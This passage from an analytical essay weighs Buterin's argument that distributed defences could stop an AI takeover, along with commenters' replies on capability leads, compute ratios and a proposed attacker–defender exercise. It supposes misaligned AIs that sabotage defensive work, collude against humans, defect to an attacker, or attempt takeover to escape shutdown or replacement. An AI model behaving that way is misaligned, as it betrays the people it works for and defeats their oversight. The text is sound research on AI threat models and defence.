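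Their reply depends on an attacker that can bring far more ability to each target than any criminal has. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from past technology can't rule out such an attacker. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, makes the related point that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

### Buterin's defenders and the size of the lead

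Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, assumes very powerful AI for the sake of argument and still thinks defence could work. His essay responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and others in which misaligned AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) republished the essay with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

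Buterin's main objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in buildings. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. Like the eight-stage calculation, this estimate combines several moderate obstacles into a large one, here for the defenders, and it also relies on the layers not failing together.

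Buterin expects the same pattern in software and persuasion. Developers could use AI to find nearly all the serious flaws in a program before releasing it, and people could have their own AI to warn them when a stronger one was manipulating them. He says this will work only if the leading AI does not control everyone's physical security, cannot hack all the defences at once, and does not dominate the information people receive so completely that they don't bother to defend themselves. He therefore prefers many local defences to one central system, which a powerful AI could take over and turn against people.

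All this assumes that defenders have an AI not far behind the attacker's. Buterin himself says that defence becomes unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead turns into a large one. For example, a six-month lead makes an AI twice as capable as its rival if abilities double every six months, and 64 times as capable if they double every month.

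Kokotajlo expects something closer to the second case. He thinks an AI six months behind would probably lose, but he would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would also need an AI that was on humanity's side, and he expects the extra work this requires to take a company more than three months. Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on the essay, replies that building factories and robots takes years, so six months may not matter much. If he is right, defenders can catch up while the attacker is still building, but not if the attacker needs only software.

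A second disagreement is about whose side the other AIs would take. Abram Demski, another commenter, notes that the defensive technology would itself come from AIs, which could quietly do a poor job of anything that threatened their plans. Davidson suggests separately asking human experts for their best ideas and checking whether the AI has left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubts that such omissions would convince enough people inside a company that the AI was hostile. Lukas Finnveden, like Karnofsky, worries that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humans. Davidson thinks one of them might inform on the others if people offered it a credible reward, and that courts and contracts make people's promises more credible. Finnveden favours such offers but puts the chance that people would offer enough below 50%.

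The amount of compute that defenders own matters much less if the AIs running on it have joined the attacker. Suppose defenders have 90 GPUs for every 10 that the attacker has. If the AIs on a third of the defenders' GPUs change sides, the defenders have 60 and the attacker has 40, so the defenders' advantage falls from a factor of 9 to 1.5. If the AIs on half of them change sides, the attacker has 55 and the defenders have 45.

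Defences that would probably stop a takeover might still not deter an AI from attempting one. Buterin thinks a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a comfortable position. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that an AI expecting its developer to shut it down or replace it has less to lose, so it might attempt a takeover even at poor odds. Such attempts could come from AIs weaker than their opponents, and would warn people if they recognised what had happened.

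Exercises could help resolve the disagreement about how much a six-month lead in models matters. Researchers could give the attacker the strongest model, give the defenders models three, six and twelve months older, and increase the defenders' compute until they won as often as the attacker. If six times the compute made up for a six-month lag, the defenders' larger total compute would be a real advantage against a moderately better model. If no amount of compute made up for it, their GPUs would be of little use against the attacker unless they could trust a newer model to run on them.
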